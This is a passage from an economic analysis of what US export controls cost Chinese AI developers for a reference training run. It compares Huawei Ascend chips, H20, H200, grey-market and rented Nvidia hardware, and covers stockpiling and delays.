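If all 50,000 chips were 910Cs, their utilization was only about 9%. It could have been about 18% if Meituan counted processors rather than chips, since each 910C contains two processors that software addresses separately. Both figures are somewhat too low because the six-operation rule leaves out the work of relating tokens in a long text to one another. Even so, they are well below the roughly 35% of FP16 peak that DeepSeek-V3, a model of similar design, reached on H800s in 2024, based on the chip-hours in DeepSeek's technical report. DeepSeek did much of that arithmetic in FP8, which the 910C does not support.

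Meituan's engineers started from a worse position, but 杨 reports that they cut the daily failure rate by more than 70% and raised utilization at least 1.5-fold. They completed the run without having to discard work and restart from an earlier saved copy. This is a clear advance on DeepSeek's experience a year earlier, although Meituan has not published the failure rate itself.

*TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), by China Telecom's Xingchen AGI Lab, describes training a 285-billion-parameter model on 8,192 910Cs. The 910C is fast at multiplying tables of numbers but relatively slow at other arithmetic and at reading memory, so the team chose a network with 45 wide layers over one with 60 narrower layers. This raised training speed by about 10%. In tests on 1,024 processors, a new way of dividing the model among them cut the time per training step from 36.4 to 31.8 seconds. Three further changes,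 tested separately, each saved between 7% and 15%. If those savings compounded, a step would take about 23 seconds, and the same hardware would do about 60% more work in a given time than it did at 36.4 seconds per step.

Some of the losses grow with the size of the cluster. The CPUs that send work to the AI chips sometimes fall behind, and one delayed chip holds up the rest. Reserving CPU cores for this job raised throughput by 1–2% on 512 chips and by 5–10% on 8,192. Results from small clusters are therefore likely to overstate the utilization of large ones.

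Developers have trained other models on domestic hardware. China Telecom trained a published 29-billion-parameter model entirely on Ascends and is now training models with over a trillion parameters. 凤凰网科技 reports that iFlytek trained all its Spark models on Ascends and that Baidu trained Ernie 5.1 on its own Kunlun chips. An 8-billion-parameter robotics model was trained on a thousand chips from Moore Threads, another Chinese designer.

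Adapting a finished model takes less computation than training one from scratch. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes further training of all 1.6 trillion parameters of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Ascends. The cluster had about 1,000 910Cs, according to James's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (2026). DeepSeek had reportedly trained the original on Nvidia chips. It now plans to train its next model, V5, on Ascends, according to a Chinese press report summarized in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

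### The labour of leaving Nvidia's software

Most AI code relies on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and on other developers' years of work on it. When Meituan began moving to Chinese-made chips in 2023, its engineers had to write many basic training routines themselves, including versions that give exactly the same result every time. They also rewrote others that were not precise enough. 凤凰网科技 notes that developers using Nvidia chips can usually use ready-made routines.

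Figures for the effort involved are rare, but the same article reports that when iFlytek moved its training to Ascends in 2023, Huawei assigned several hundred people to the project, and at its peak more than 1,000 engineers were working at iFlytek's headquarters in Hefei. At an assumed $100,000 a year each, 1,000 engineers would cost $100 million a year. That is about five times the cost of the reference run on H200s, which would be about $20 million at the late-2025 rental price that IFP uses.

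A developer pays most of this cost once, though, and can spread it over many runs. Huawei also bore part of it for iFlytek. Shared code should reduce it further. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026) reports that DeepSeek released DeepInfer, its software for running models on Ascend chips, on 1 December 2026. But DeepInfer is for serving users, so it does little for a laboratory that wants to train models.

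### The reference run on Ascend chips

The first three costs can be combined using IFP's breakdown of a large cluster's cost, which is based on Epoch AI data: 71% for servers, 19% for networking and 10% for energy. For the same peak speed as a cluster of H200s, a 910C cluster costs 1.16 times as much for servers. It needs 1.32 times as many chips, and networking costs rise in proportion. It also uses 1.44 times as much power. If the H200s run at 40% utilization, the premium is

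premium = (0.71 × 1.16 + 0.19 × 1.32 + 0.10 × 1.44) × (40% ÷ utilization) = 1.22 × (40% ÷ utilization).

A buyer with free access to chips could also choose B300s, which IFP estimates cost about a third less to train on than H200s. The last column of the table uses B300s.

| Utilization of the 910C | Basis | Chip-hours | Time on 10,000 chips | Premium over H200s | Premium over B300s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
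| 40% | Same as Nvidia chips | 9 million | 39 days | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 32% | DeepSeek researchers' finding | 12 million | 48 days | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 18% | LongCat-2.0, if each 910C counted as two chips | 21 million | 86 days | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| 9% | LongCat-2.0, if each 910C counted as one | 41 million | 171 days | 5.4 | 8.1 |

The run would realistically cost 1.5 to 5.4 times as much as on H200s, or about $30 million to $110 million. The lower end assumes that a large training cluster loses no more efficiency than DeepSeek's researchers found, which no published run of this size has shown. The upper end may be too high for a second attempt, because Meituan was still improving its software. If H200s reached only 35% utilization, as H800s did for DeepSeek-V3, every premium in the table would fall by an eighth.

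These figures exclude labour and use 2025 prices. Huawei recently raised the price of its newer Ascend 950DT by 60%, citing scarce components, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). If the price of the 910C also rose by 60% while American prices stayed the same, the premiums would be about 40% higher.

### Output, yield and the newest Ascends

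Huawei's list price matters only to customers it can supply. McGuire cites three estimates of 2025 output, which differ by up to a factor of two: 200,000 AI chips for all of China from the US Commerce Department, 300,000 to 400,000 from people familiar with Huawei's plans, and 200,000 to 300,000 finished Huawei chips from SemiAnalysis. McGuire also tests a deliberately high figure of 800,000, twice the highest public estimate. If annual output is 200,000 to 400,000 chips, Meituan's cluster alone would equal between an eighth and a quarter of it.

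Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910C chips in 2026. For the same year, McGuire assumed one million Huawei AI chips of all types in the central case and two million in the high case. Huawei acknowledged at its September 2026 conference that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

One reason is low manufacturing yield, which is the share of chips that work. Reuters reported in November 2024 that the 910C's yield was about 20% and would need to exceed 70% for the chip to be commercially viable. The Financial Times put Huawei's yield at close to 40% in February 2025. Getting one working processor means paying to make five at a 20% yield, or two and a half at 40%. More are lost in assembly. Industry sources told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank,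 in March 2025 that about three-quarters of 910Cs survived the step that joins the two processors and their memory.

Better yields might not mean more finished chips, because the supply of memory also limits output. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could obtain up to 1.5 million processors in 2025, enough for 750,000 910Cs, but had enough high-bandwidth memory for less than half that number. The United States had restricted sales of this memory to China in December 2024. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had also made nearly three million Ascend processors in 2023 and 2024 in breach of the controls, so output in 2025 is a poor measure of what Chinese factories can make by themselves.

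Developers who want chips for training must also compete with those who want them to serve users. The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia to run its models. That is about a third of the 500,000 Ascend 950s in McGuire's central case for all of 2026.

The Ascend 950 family, Huawei's current generation, adds FP8 at about 1,000 trillion FLOP/s, or half the H200's speed, according to Huawei's 2025 roadmap. Its TPP is lower than the 910C's, which McGuire says may be a sign that Chinese factories struggle to make faster chips in quantity. Huawei began renting out Ascend 950 clusters in China on 30 September 2026 and planned to offer them abroad from 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). Renting lets a laboratory use the chips without buying them,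 but the rented chips come from the same limited supply.

For a training run of 10^25 FLOP, the shortage mostly affects which laboratories get chips and when. At 20% utilization, 400,000 910Cs could finish such a run in two days. A run a hundred times larger would occupy all of them for more than six months, so a laboratory could not get enough chips for it at any list price.

### Do the controls speed up Chinese supply?

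Critics argue that the controls undermine themselves because Chinese developers who cannot buy from Nvidia give Huawei revenue, engineering help and a reason to improve. As Huawei's chips get better, they argue, the premium shrinks. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research linking the restrictions to more domestic substitution. In the paper's own data, Chinese developers copied open language-model projects much more often around major US policy events, while American developers barely changed their behaviour. Chinese research also shifted after 2022 toward methods that need less computing power. Both findings are evidence of adaptation in software, but they are little help in estimating how many chips Huawei can make.

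The critics' strongest evidence comes from Huawei's customers and its schedule. LongCat-2.0 succeeded within a year of the report that DeepSeek had failed. Huawei lost access to the latest foreign high-bandwidth memory and now designs its own. It has also moved up the release of the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) gives a release date in the first quarter of 2027 and a memory bandwidth of 9.6 TB/s, twice the H200's. McGuire had expected no Huawei chip to outperform the H200 until the end of 2027.

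ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that Huawei's Eric Xu also said Ascend chips were now outselling Nvidia's in China. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Nvidia was selling almost nothing there by then.

McGuire argues that the controls are working because other US rules deny China the machines it needs to make better chips. The best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025, and Nvidia's and Huawei's roadmaps at the time implied a seventeenfold gap by the second half of 2027. Even under the high production assumptions, Huawei's total computing power output would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027. The earlier release of the Ascend 960 narrows the quality gap for some months but does not remove the limits on quantity. On 6 December 2026, MiniMax's founder named limited computing power as the biggest constraint on the company's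 new M4 model (Chi and Xu, 2026, *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*).

The two sides mostly describe different parts of the premium. Chinese engineers have reduced the losses from software and failures, and the work they share lowers labour costs for later teams. But hardware prices have risen, as with the 60% increase on the 950DT, because the controls on equipment and memory limit supply while demand grows. So far there is better evidence that the controls have made Ascend chips easier to use than that they have made the chips cheaper or more plentiful.

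It is also unclear how much of the progress would have happened without the chip controls. IFP argued in 2025 that American sales would add to China's computing power without displacing Huawei, because Beijing would reserve customers for domestic chips anyway and Huawei could not meet the remaining demand. Events in 2026 support the first reason. When Washington allowed H200 sales, Beijing kept most of the chips out of the mainland.

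## Delay, stockpiles and the price of waiting

The premiums calculated so far are in money, but the controls also delay training. Chips reach China later because buyers have to wait for licences, grey-market dealers or Huawei's factories. A smaller or slower cluster then takes longer to finish the same training run. Developers can avoid part of the wait by buying chips before a restriction takes effect, but stockpiling them is also expensive.

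### The same run on slower chips

The table shows how long the reference run takes in FP16 if every chip reaches 40% utilization.

| Chip | Chip-hours | Time on 2,000 chips | Time on 10,000 chips | Chips needed to finish in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 47 million | 2.7 years | 196 days | 65,000 |
| H200 | 7.0 million | 146 days | 29 days | 9,800 |
| B300 | 3.1 million | 64 days | 13 days | 4,300 |

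Assuming the same utilization for all three chips may overstate the H20's training time. Its memory and links are fast relative to its arithmetic, so it should spend less time waiting for data. But even at 100% utilization, which no run reaches, 10,000 H20s would need 78 days, more than two and a half times as long as the H200s at the assumed utilization.

A developer can make up for slow chips by using more of them, but large clusters are harder to keep synchronized. US rules also bar exporters from shipping even a weak chip like the H20 to China if it will go into a "supercomputer" above a certain size. In a paper published just before the H20 itself needed a licence, IFP calculated that a data centre would have to use fewer than about 2,700 H20s to stay under that limit. The reference run would take two years on a cluster of that size. IFP thought Chinese companies were likely building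 larger clusters anyway, so the limit probably slowed them less than this figure implies.

The lost time matters more when a laboratory learns from one run before it starts the next. In the time 10,000 H20s take to complete the reference run once, 10,000 B300s could complete it 15 times, which gives their users many chances to correct mistakes.

### How long everyone waits

Developers outside China also wait for chips. In November 2026, new orders for B300 servers took 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, according to supply-chain sources cited by Stan. Orders for the GB300, which Nvidia sells in racks of 72 chips, took 14 to 26 weeks. Only the part of a Chinese developer's wait that exceeds these times can be attributed to the controls.

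A Chinese laboratory with chips in stock may finish a single run no later than an American laboratory that has to order them. An American laboratory that orders 10,000 B300s today will finish the reference run in 28 to 42 weeks, including delivery and two weeks of training. A Chinese laboratory that already owns 10,000 H20s and starts today will finish in 28 weeks. The American laboratory gains its advantage from the second run onward, when each run takes it two weeks instead of 28.

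The H200 sales are harder to classify. ByteDance and Tencent each received their first 10,000 or so chips within about 36 weeks of Trump's announcement, and some buyers of B300s waited at least as long that autumn. The two governments' restrictions more clearly affected the number of chips, which was a tenth of what Washington had cleared.

### Converting a premium into years

A developer who can't afford the premium can wait for computing to get cheaper. Suppose the reference run costs C today for a buyer with free access to chips, and k × C for a buyer in a restricted state. If the hardware cost per FLOP falls by a factor g each year, the restricted buyer's cost after t years is k × C ÷ g^t. This equals C when g^t = k, so

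years of waiting = ln k ÷ ln g.

The result is the time until the restricted buyer can do the training run for what an unrestricted buyer pays now. The restricted buyer will still pay a premium then, because the unrestricted buyer's costs will have fallen too.

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) measures the trends needed to estimate g. Between the mid-2000s and 2025, the FP16 speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years (a factor of 1.62 a year), while their release prices doubled every 5.03 years (a factor of 1.15 a year). Dividing the growth in speed by the growth in price gives a g of about 1.4.

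Some other studies, which cover more kinds of chips, found that annual growth in speed was 26 to 37 percentage points lower. With a difference of 26 points and the same price trend, g is about 1.2.

| Premium | Years of waiting if g = 1.4 | Years of waiting if g = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 8.8 |

The wait depends heavily on g, which is hard to estimate, and on the premium staying constant. Better algorithms would shorten the wait for a developer who wants a model of a given quality, because that model would need less computation.

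The same trends give a rough idea of how far behind the legally available chips are. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the change in US policy on the H200 reduced the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from a factor of 23.6 to 3.54. If performance doubles every 1.43 years, the gap shrank from 6.5 years of progress to 2.6. These figures overstate the disadvantage to a developer, who can use more of the slower chips and pays less for each. Nvidia stopped shipping H200s in November 2026, so the policy change has done little to narrow the gap in practice.

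The conversion stopped working in 2026 because it requires computing to get cheaper every year, and renting a B300 cost 58% more in November 2026 than a year earlier. For a renter, g was therefore about 0.63. The logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so the formula gives a negative number of years, and no amount of waiting at that rate would have helped. Waiting was costlier still on the grey market, where the price of a B300 server rose more than fivefold.

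Nvidia's chips kept improving during that year, but demand for computing grew faster than supply, so the owners of chips could charge more for them. The estimate of 1.4 is based on release prices, which don't capture this scarcity. Stan reports that the head of Liquid Compute, the company behind the rental index, expects rents to keep falling, as they have since November. If they do, waiting will start to save money again.

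### Buying ahead of the deadline

Instead of waiting, a company can buy chips before a restriction takes effect and train on them afterwards. It pays the pre-restriction price for these chips and doesn't pay the premium until it runs out of them or they become too old to be worth using.

Chinese internet companies placed large orders in 2023, while Nvidia could still sell them its first downgraded chips. By August, Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 A800s worth $1 billion for delivery that year, and another $4 billion of processors for 2024, according to a Financial Times report carried by The Sun Malaysia. Together, the A800s could complete the reference run in about nine days.

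It is hard to say how much of this was stockpiling. Nvidia responded that internet and cloud companies spend billions of dollars on data-centre equipment every year and often order many months ahead (Qian, 2023, *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says*).

Ordering early also helps only if the chips arrive in time. By autumn 2023, Chinese companies' orders for 2024 had passed $5 billion, and Nvidia was trying to deliver some of them before the new limits began in mid-November. On 24 October, Nvidia disclosed that the government had put the limits into force immediately (Fortune, 2023). Buyers lost more than three weeks of expected deliveries.

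The supply of chips that did arrive lasted a long time. The H800 was on the market for nearly seven months, by IFP's count, and Tencent was the first to order it. In November 2023, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the company had enough H800s for at least a couple more generations of its Hunyuan family of AI models, according to Bloomberg. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s in 2024, after legal sales had ended.

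Purchases of the H20 were larger still. China imported almost $18 billion worth between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the licence requirement of April 2025, equal to about 220,000 H100s in computing power, according to Epoch AI. Shortly before the requirement, IFP estimated that China already had roughly one million H20s. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered 1.3 million more for $16 billion, or about $12,300 each. At that price, $18 billion would buy nearly 1.5 million H20s. If IFP's estimate is right, about a third of the new order arrived before the licence requirement stopped deliveries.

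Huawei stockpiled processors and memory. SemiAnalysis counts more than 2.9 million Ascend processors that TSMC made for Huawei, enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs before assembly losses. It says Huawei also stockpiled 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs.

Advance warning made the memory stockpile possible. IFP says the plan to restrict memory sales leaked nearly six months before the rule came out in December 2024. Samsung shipped seven million memory stacks to China in the last month before the restrictions, according to The Decoder's summary of SemiAnalysis's research.

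In 2025 SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to use up its stock of TSMC processors within nine months and to ship 805,000 Ascend chips that year, up from 507,000 in 2024. McGuire attributes a much lower figure for 2025 to SemiAnalysis, so it is unclear how fast the stock shrank.

Forecasts of Huawei's output in 2026 also differed widely. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) cites SemiAnalysis's prediction that the total computing power of the chips Huawei makes would fall by more than half that year, and Bloomberg's that it would rise by about two-thirds. IFP calculated that China would make enough memory in 2026 for only 275,000 910C chips. Huawei's 60% price increase for the Ascend 950DT is consistent with cheap foreign parts running out, but strong demand could also explain it.

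### What it costs to hold a stock

Chips that a company buys before it needs them tie up capital and lose value as better ones come out. Suppose that capital costs 5% a year and that g is 1.4. A company that leaves chips unused for t years then pays more for its computing than an unrestricted company that buys new chips at the end of that time, by a factor of

premium from stockpiling = (1.05 × 1.4)^t.

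Buying chips ahead saves money only if the premium on a later purchase would be higher than about 1.5 after one year, 2.2 after two or 3.2 after three. By this measure, the grey-market premium of 4.4 in late November 2026 would have justified storing chips unused for almost four years. In practice, companies start using their chips when they arrive, and the value they get in the meantime lowers the cost of buying early.

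Tencent's 2026 accounts give an idea of how much capital is involved. *腾讯控股：第三季度录得负自由现金流691亿元，资本开支付款651亿元* (TMTPost, 2026) reports that the company's free cash flow in the third quarter was minus 69.1 billion yuan, but would have been plus 16.9 billion without advance payments for computing power. The advance payments therefore came to 86 billion yuan, or about $12 billion, in three months. They paid for serving users and cloud customers as well as for training. *小微日活3000万* (卫夕指北, 2026), a commentary on Tencent's results, notes that the company went from 146.9 billion yuan of net cash at the end of March to 13.7 billion of net debt at the end of September. Tying up $12 billion for a year at 5% costs about $600 million, enough to pay for the reference run on rented B300s more than 25 times.

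Paying in advance also exposes a company to changes in the rules. In November, James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer, said the company was withdrawing from some prepaid contracts because of recent changes. It expects to get some money back. Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026) reports that prepayments should now decline, and may reverse in some quarters, because Tencent has secured the long-term contracts it wanted.

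When prices rise, stockpiled chips gain value, but using them for training means giving up more income from selling their computing power. Tencent's managers said in mid-2026 that they could resell computing power they had paid for a few months earlier at a profit of more than 30%, according to 卫夕指北. They said at the time that they wouldn't resell it, but by the third quarter the company was renting more of its capacity to outside customers.

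For chips bought before the surge, the training cost in a company's accounts can be far below the rent it gives up by using them. A company that paid $570,000 for a B300 server in China at the end of 2025 and uses it constantly for four years has an amortized cost (the purchase price spread over the hours of use) of about $2.80 per chip-hour, including networking, buildings and electricity. The reference run would then cost about $9 million in its accounts. If the company could rent the same chips out at $7.19 an hour, the price outside China in late November 2026, it would give up $22 million in rent by doing the run. Its accounts would show almost no premium, but it would have the same reason as anyone else to hesitate before a large training run.

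### Delays on record

Chinese executives have complained about chip supply for years. IFP quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had never been the company's problem, but that bans on advanced chips were. The best-known delayed project is the successor to DeepSeek's R1, which was held up after the failed attempt to train it on Ascends. The controls caused that delay only to the extent that DeepSeek turned to Ascends because it lacked Nvidia chips, rather than because the Chinese authorities encouraged it to.

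Tencent's statements cover a longer period and suggest that stockpiles delayed the effect on training by about three years. After his reassurance in 2023, Lau said in May 2025 that the company should have enough high-end chips to train "a few more generations" of models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Tencent boasts of 'strong stockpile' of AI GPUs*. Late that year he said that Tencent had enough chips for its own use but that its cloud business would be growing faster if it had more, according to 快科技. Tencent serves itself first when chips are scarce, so the shortage affected developers who rent from it before it affected Tencent's own models. Lau had reason to reassure investors. Tencent also kept adding chips and rented capacity during these years, so the 2023 stockpile can't account for the whole delay.

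On 18 November 2026, the day before the US rule on renting abroad took effect, Lau said that training would suffer and that the next version of Hunyuan might take longer. Tencent had released a new version or preview about every two months since the spring, and the market had expected the next one around the end of the year, according to 卫夕指北. Mitchell said the company could run its models for users very effectively on a surprisingly small number of Chinese chips, so the delay should mainly affect training.

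Lau's statement is strong evidence that renting abroad had been important to Tencent, but it is a forecast, and no one yet knows how late the model will be. Tencent's earlier progress also depended on more than chips. Lau said that the company had rebuilt the Hunyuan team from scratch and brought it into China's leading group in less than a year, which suggests that staff and organization had held the model back.

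Other companies may face similar delays. Wei Sun, an analyst at the research firm Counterpoint, said in late November that US restrictions were delaying Chinese models, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly over the coming year and return to its previous pace in 2028.

Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says Chinese models could lag their competitors by up to nine months. Ahmed blames export controls, Chinese chips that are still maturing, and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the output of a stronger one). The lag caused by chips alone is therefore probably shorter. The causes are hard to separate, though, because a laboratory with fewer chips has more reason to rely on distillation, so a crackdown hurts it more.

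A nine-month lag is also much shorter than the premiums would suggest. With a g of 1.4, it corresponds to a premium of only 1.3, while the estimated premiums of 1.5 to 5.4 for training on Ascends correspond to waits of one to five years. Most leading Chinese laboratories never had to choose between paying those premiums and waiting, because they could train on Nvidia chips bought earlier or rented abroad. They also saved computation by learning from American models and published research. The lag could grow in 2027 if they lose rented capacity and access to American models as their older chips wear out.

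## The total premium by route, run size and country

Since 2024, a Chinese developer could have paid between one and about six times the American price for the same training run, depending on how they got the chips. The table compares each route with one benchmark, a developer in the United States who buys B300 servers at $550,000 each and uses them constantly for four years. *Prices of Nvidia’s B300 server at $1 million in China* (Pan, Mo and Chen, 2026) gave $550,000 as the American price in April. This developer pays about $2.80 per chip-hour, including networking, buildings and electricity, or $8.7 million for the reference run.

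| Route | Date | Cost of the run | Premium | Range | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Early 2025 | $51 million | 5.9 | 3.9–7.2 | Networking costs rise in line with the number of chips |
| H200 without the 25% charge | Second half of 2026 | $13 million | 1.5 | 1.2–1.8 | Purchase prices are proportional to rents |
| H200 with the 25% charge | Second half of 2026 | $15 million | 1.7 | 1.4–2.1 | Nvidia passes on the whole charge |
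| Grey-market B300 | End of 2025 | $9 million | 1.1 | 1.1–1.4 | One press report represents the market |
| Grey-market B300 | Late November 2026 | $38 million | 4.4 | 3.8–5.1 | Sellers can supply hundreds of servers at the quoted price |
| Ascend 910C | Mid-2026 | $35 million | 4.1 | 2.3–8.1 | Meituan's throughput is a good guide to utilization |
| Rental abroad | October 2026 | $24 million | 1.0 | 1.0–1.3 | Chinese customers paid the same rents as others |

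The H20 is the most expensive because Nvidia priced it for running models, which its fast memory does well. At about $12,000, it cost $81 per trillion FLOP/s of FP16 speed, compared with about $27 for an H200 if a board of eight costs $215,000. A developer also needs 6.7 times as many H20s. With IFP's cost shares, and assuming that an H20 server draws three-quarters as much power as an H200 server,

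premium over H200s = 0.71 × 3.0 + 0.19 × 6.7 + 0.10 × 5.0 = 3.9.

The 5.9 in the table is 3.9 multiplied by 1.5, IFP's estimate of what H200s cost relative to B300s. B300s were not on sale in early 2025, so 3.9 is the fairer figure for that time. The low end of the H20's range assumes 60% utilization, and the high end assumes that the rest of the server costs as much as in an H200 machine.

The 25% charge raises the cost of an H200 run by 12% if it applies only to the chips and by 18% if it applies to whole servers. The dollar figures for Ascend chips are lower than the $30 million to $110 million given earlier because the earlier range was based on the cost of renting an H200, which is higher than the cost of owning one.

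The rental row compares renters with other renters because developers everywhere paid more to rent chips by the hour than to own them. Large customers could get much lower rates. Tencent agreed to rent 100,000 chips from Oracle's data centres in Southeast Asia for about $7 billion over five years, or $1.60 per chip-hour (Downing, 2026, *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion*). Neither company has named the chips, but they are probably older models, because the price is well below the $2.80 an hour that a B300 costs its owner. If they are as fast as H100s, the reference run would cost $11 million, or 1.3 times the benchmark.

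All these figures assume training in FP16. H200s and B300s run twice as fast in FP8, which the 910C doesn't support, so the Ascend premium could double against a rival that trains entirely in FP8.

The grey-market premium of 4.4 is relative to owning chips outside China. Relative to renting them there, the premium was 1.7 at Liquid Compute's late-November rent of $7.19 per chip-hour, and only 1.1 at the $10.85 that EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives for the same week.

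### The average chip and the next one

Few laboratories train on one kind of chip. Suppose that in October 2026 a large Chinese laboratory did half of its training on chips rented abroad, a quarter on H200s, 15% on B300s bought on the grey market at the end of 2025, and 10% on Ascends. Weighted by computation, its average premium was

0.50 × 1.0 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.15 × 1.1 + 0.10 × 4.1 = 1.45.

A month later, adding more B300s would have cost this laboratory 4.4 times the American price. If it lost its overseas chips, the remaining half of its fleet would average 1.9 times the American price. Replacing the lost half on the grey market would raise the average for the whole fleet to about 3.2 times.

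These shares are invented, but a rough calculation for the whole country gives a similar average. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China held about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. About 33% came through the grey market, 11% were H20s, and the other 56% were Chinese chips and Nvidia chips bought while they were legal. A 50% markup on grey-market servers gives a premium of 1.35, and the H20's premium over H200s is 3.9. The national average would be 1.4 if the remaining chips were all as good as H200s, and 2.4 if they were all Ascends running at 18% utilization. H200s are a reasonable benchmark for that date because, according to IFP, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still relied mainly on Hopper chips.

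The average chip price determines what a laboratory's existing models cost, but the price of the next chip matters more when the laboratory decides whether to train a larger model. The two prices were close at the end of 2025, when a grey-market B300 cost little more than one sold in the United States, but they diverged widely during 2026.

### ChinaTalk's estimate

ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* compares the costs over three years of an American and a Chinese data centre, each fixed at 400 megawatts and filled with as many chips as the power supply allows. The American one uses Nvidia's GB200, a Blackwell chip sold in racks of 72, and the Chinese one uses either H200s or Huawei's CloudMatrix 384.

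ChinaTalk estimates a chip's usable speed from its memory bandwidth, assuming that training performs 200 operations for each byte the chip reads. The last two rows of the table follow from ChinaTalk's figures.

| | US, GB200 | China, CloudMatrix 384 | China, H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | $4.0 billion | $2.4 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Hardware | $5.6 billion | $4.2 billion | $13.8 billion |
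| Electricity, staff and water | $0.8 billion | $0.4 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Total | $10.4 billion | $7.0 billion | $16.6 billion |
| Usable speed (quadrillion FLOP/s) | 248,000 | 128,000 | 227,000 |
| Cost per quadrillion FLOP/s | $42,000 | $54,000 | $73,000 |
| Premium | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.8 |

In the article's totals, the Chinese data centre with H200s reaches 91% of the American one's speed but costs 60% more. These figures don't support the article's conclusion that H200s would give China a similar amount of computing per dollar.

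For Ascends, the premium of 1.3 is far below the 4.1 in the first table, mostly because the two estimates differ on utilization, the share of a chip's peak speed that a developer can use. The bandwidth method puts the CloudMatrix at 82% of its peak speed and the GB200 at only 64%, whereas Meituan's run on domestic chips probably reached between 9% and 18%. At equal utilization, ChinaTalk's costs would give a premium of 1.7, almost the same as the 1.8 that IFP's prices give.

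For H200s, the estimates use different prices. ChinaTalk assumes $450,000 for a server, or about $56,000 per chip, compared with $36,000 for each GB200 in a rack. IFP infers prices from rents, and an H200 server rents for 55% as much as a B300 server. The bandwidth method also estimates that the H200 runs at 97% of its peak FP16 speed, which offsets part of the high price's effect on the premium. With equal utilization and the official price of about $220,000 implied by press reports in January 2026, ChinaTalk's model gives a premium of 1.6, close to IFP's 1.5. But that price may not cover a complete server, since ChinaTalk cites $215,000 for the eight-chip board alone. At $322,500, the bottom of ChinaTalk's range for a complete server, the premium would be 2.1.

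ChinaTalk also spreads the whole cost of the building over three years, which favours China because construction is cheaper there. Spreading it over 15 years would raise the Ascend premium only from 1.3 to 1.4. A commenter on the article objected that its American costs come to $26 billion per gigawatt, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang usually says $40 billion to $60 billion. The author replied that the estimate omits items such as taxes and permits but that Huang's figure may be too high. If American hardware costs more than ChinaTalk assumes, the premiums are smaller.

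The article leaves out overseas data centres and smuggled chips, so it covers only part of what Chinese developers could use. According to the article, Huawei also might not be able to make enough chips to fill the building. The 520 CloudMatrix systems would need about 200,000 910Cs, which by most estimates is between half and all of Huawei's 2025 output.

### Why larger runs have a higher premium

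A developer normally uses the cheapest chips first. Once those are busy, a larger run has to use more expensive ones, so its average premium rises.

Take a laboratory that owns 10,000 H200s and wants to finish each run within 90 days. The chips can perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in that time, so they can complete the reference run at a premium of 1.7, including the 25% charge. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need more than three times as much computing. If the laboratory buys the rest on the grey market at November 2026 prices, the average premium is

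0.31 × 1.7 + 0.69 × 4.4 = 3.6.

For a run of 10^27 FLOP, the H200s would do only 3% of the computation, and the premium would be 4.3 if enough servers were for sale. The laboratory would need about 17,000 servers, which would cost $55 billion in total. Runs above 10^26 FLOP are no longer unusual outside China. Epoch AI estimated that xAI passed that size with Grok 3 in early 2025.

The next table shows how many chips a laboratory would need to finish a run in 90 days if it used only one kind, assuming 40% utilization for Nvidia chips and 18% for the Ascends.

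| Run | B300 servers | Price in the US | Price in Shenzhen, November 2026 | Or 910Cs | Or H20s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 180 | $0.1 billion | $0.6 billion | 9,500 | 22,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 1,800 | $1 billion | $5.7 billion | 95,000 | 220,000 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 18,000 | $10 billion | $57 billion | 950,000 | 2.2 million |

These are purchase prices. The amortized cost is much lower, since the servers would still be useful after 90 days, but the buyer has to pay the full price up front. Buyers in Shenzhen need almost six times as much capital as American buyers, and even more if their own demand pushes the price up.

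### Where the limit becomes quantity

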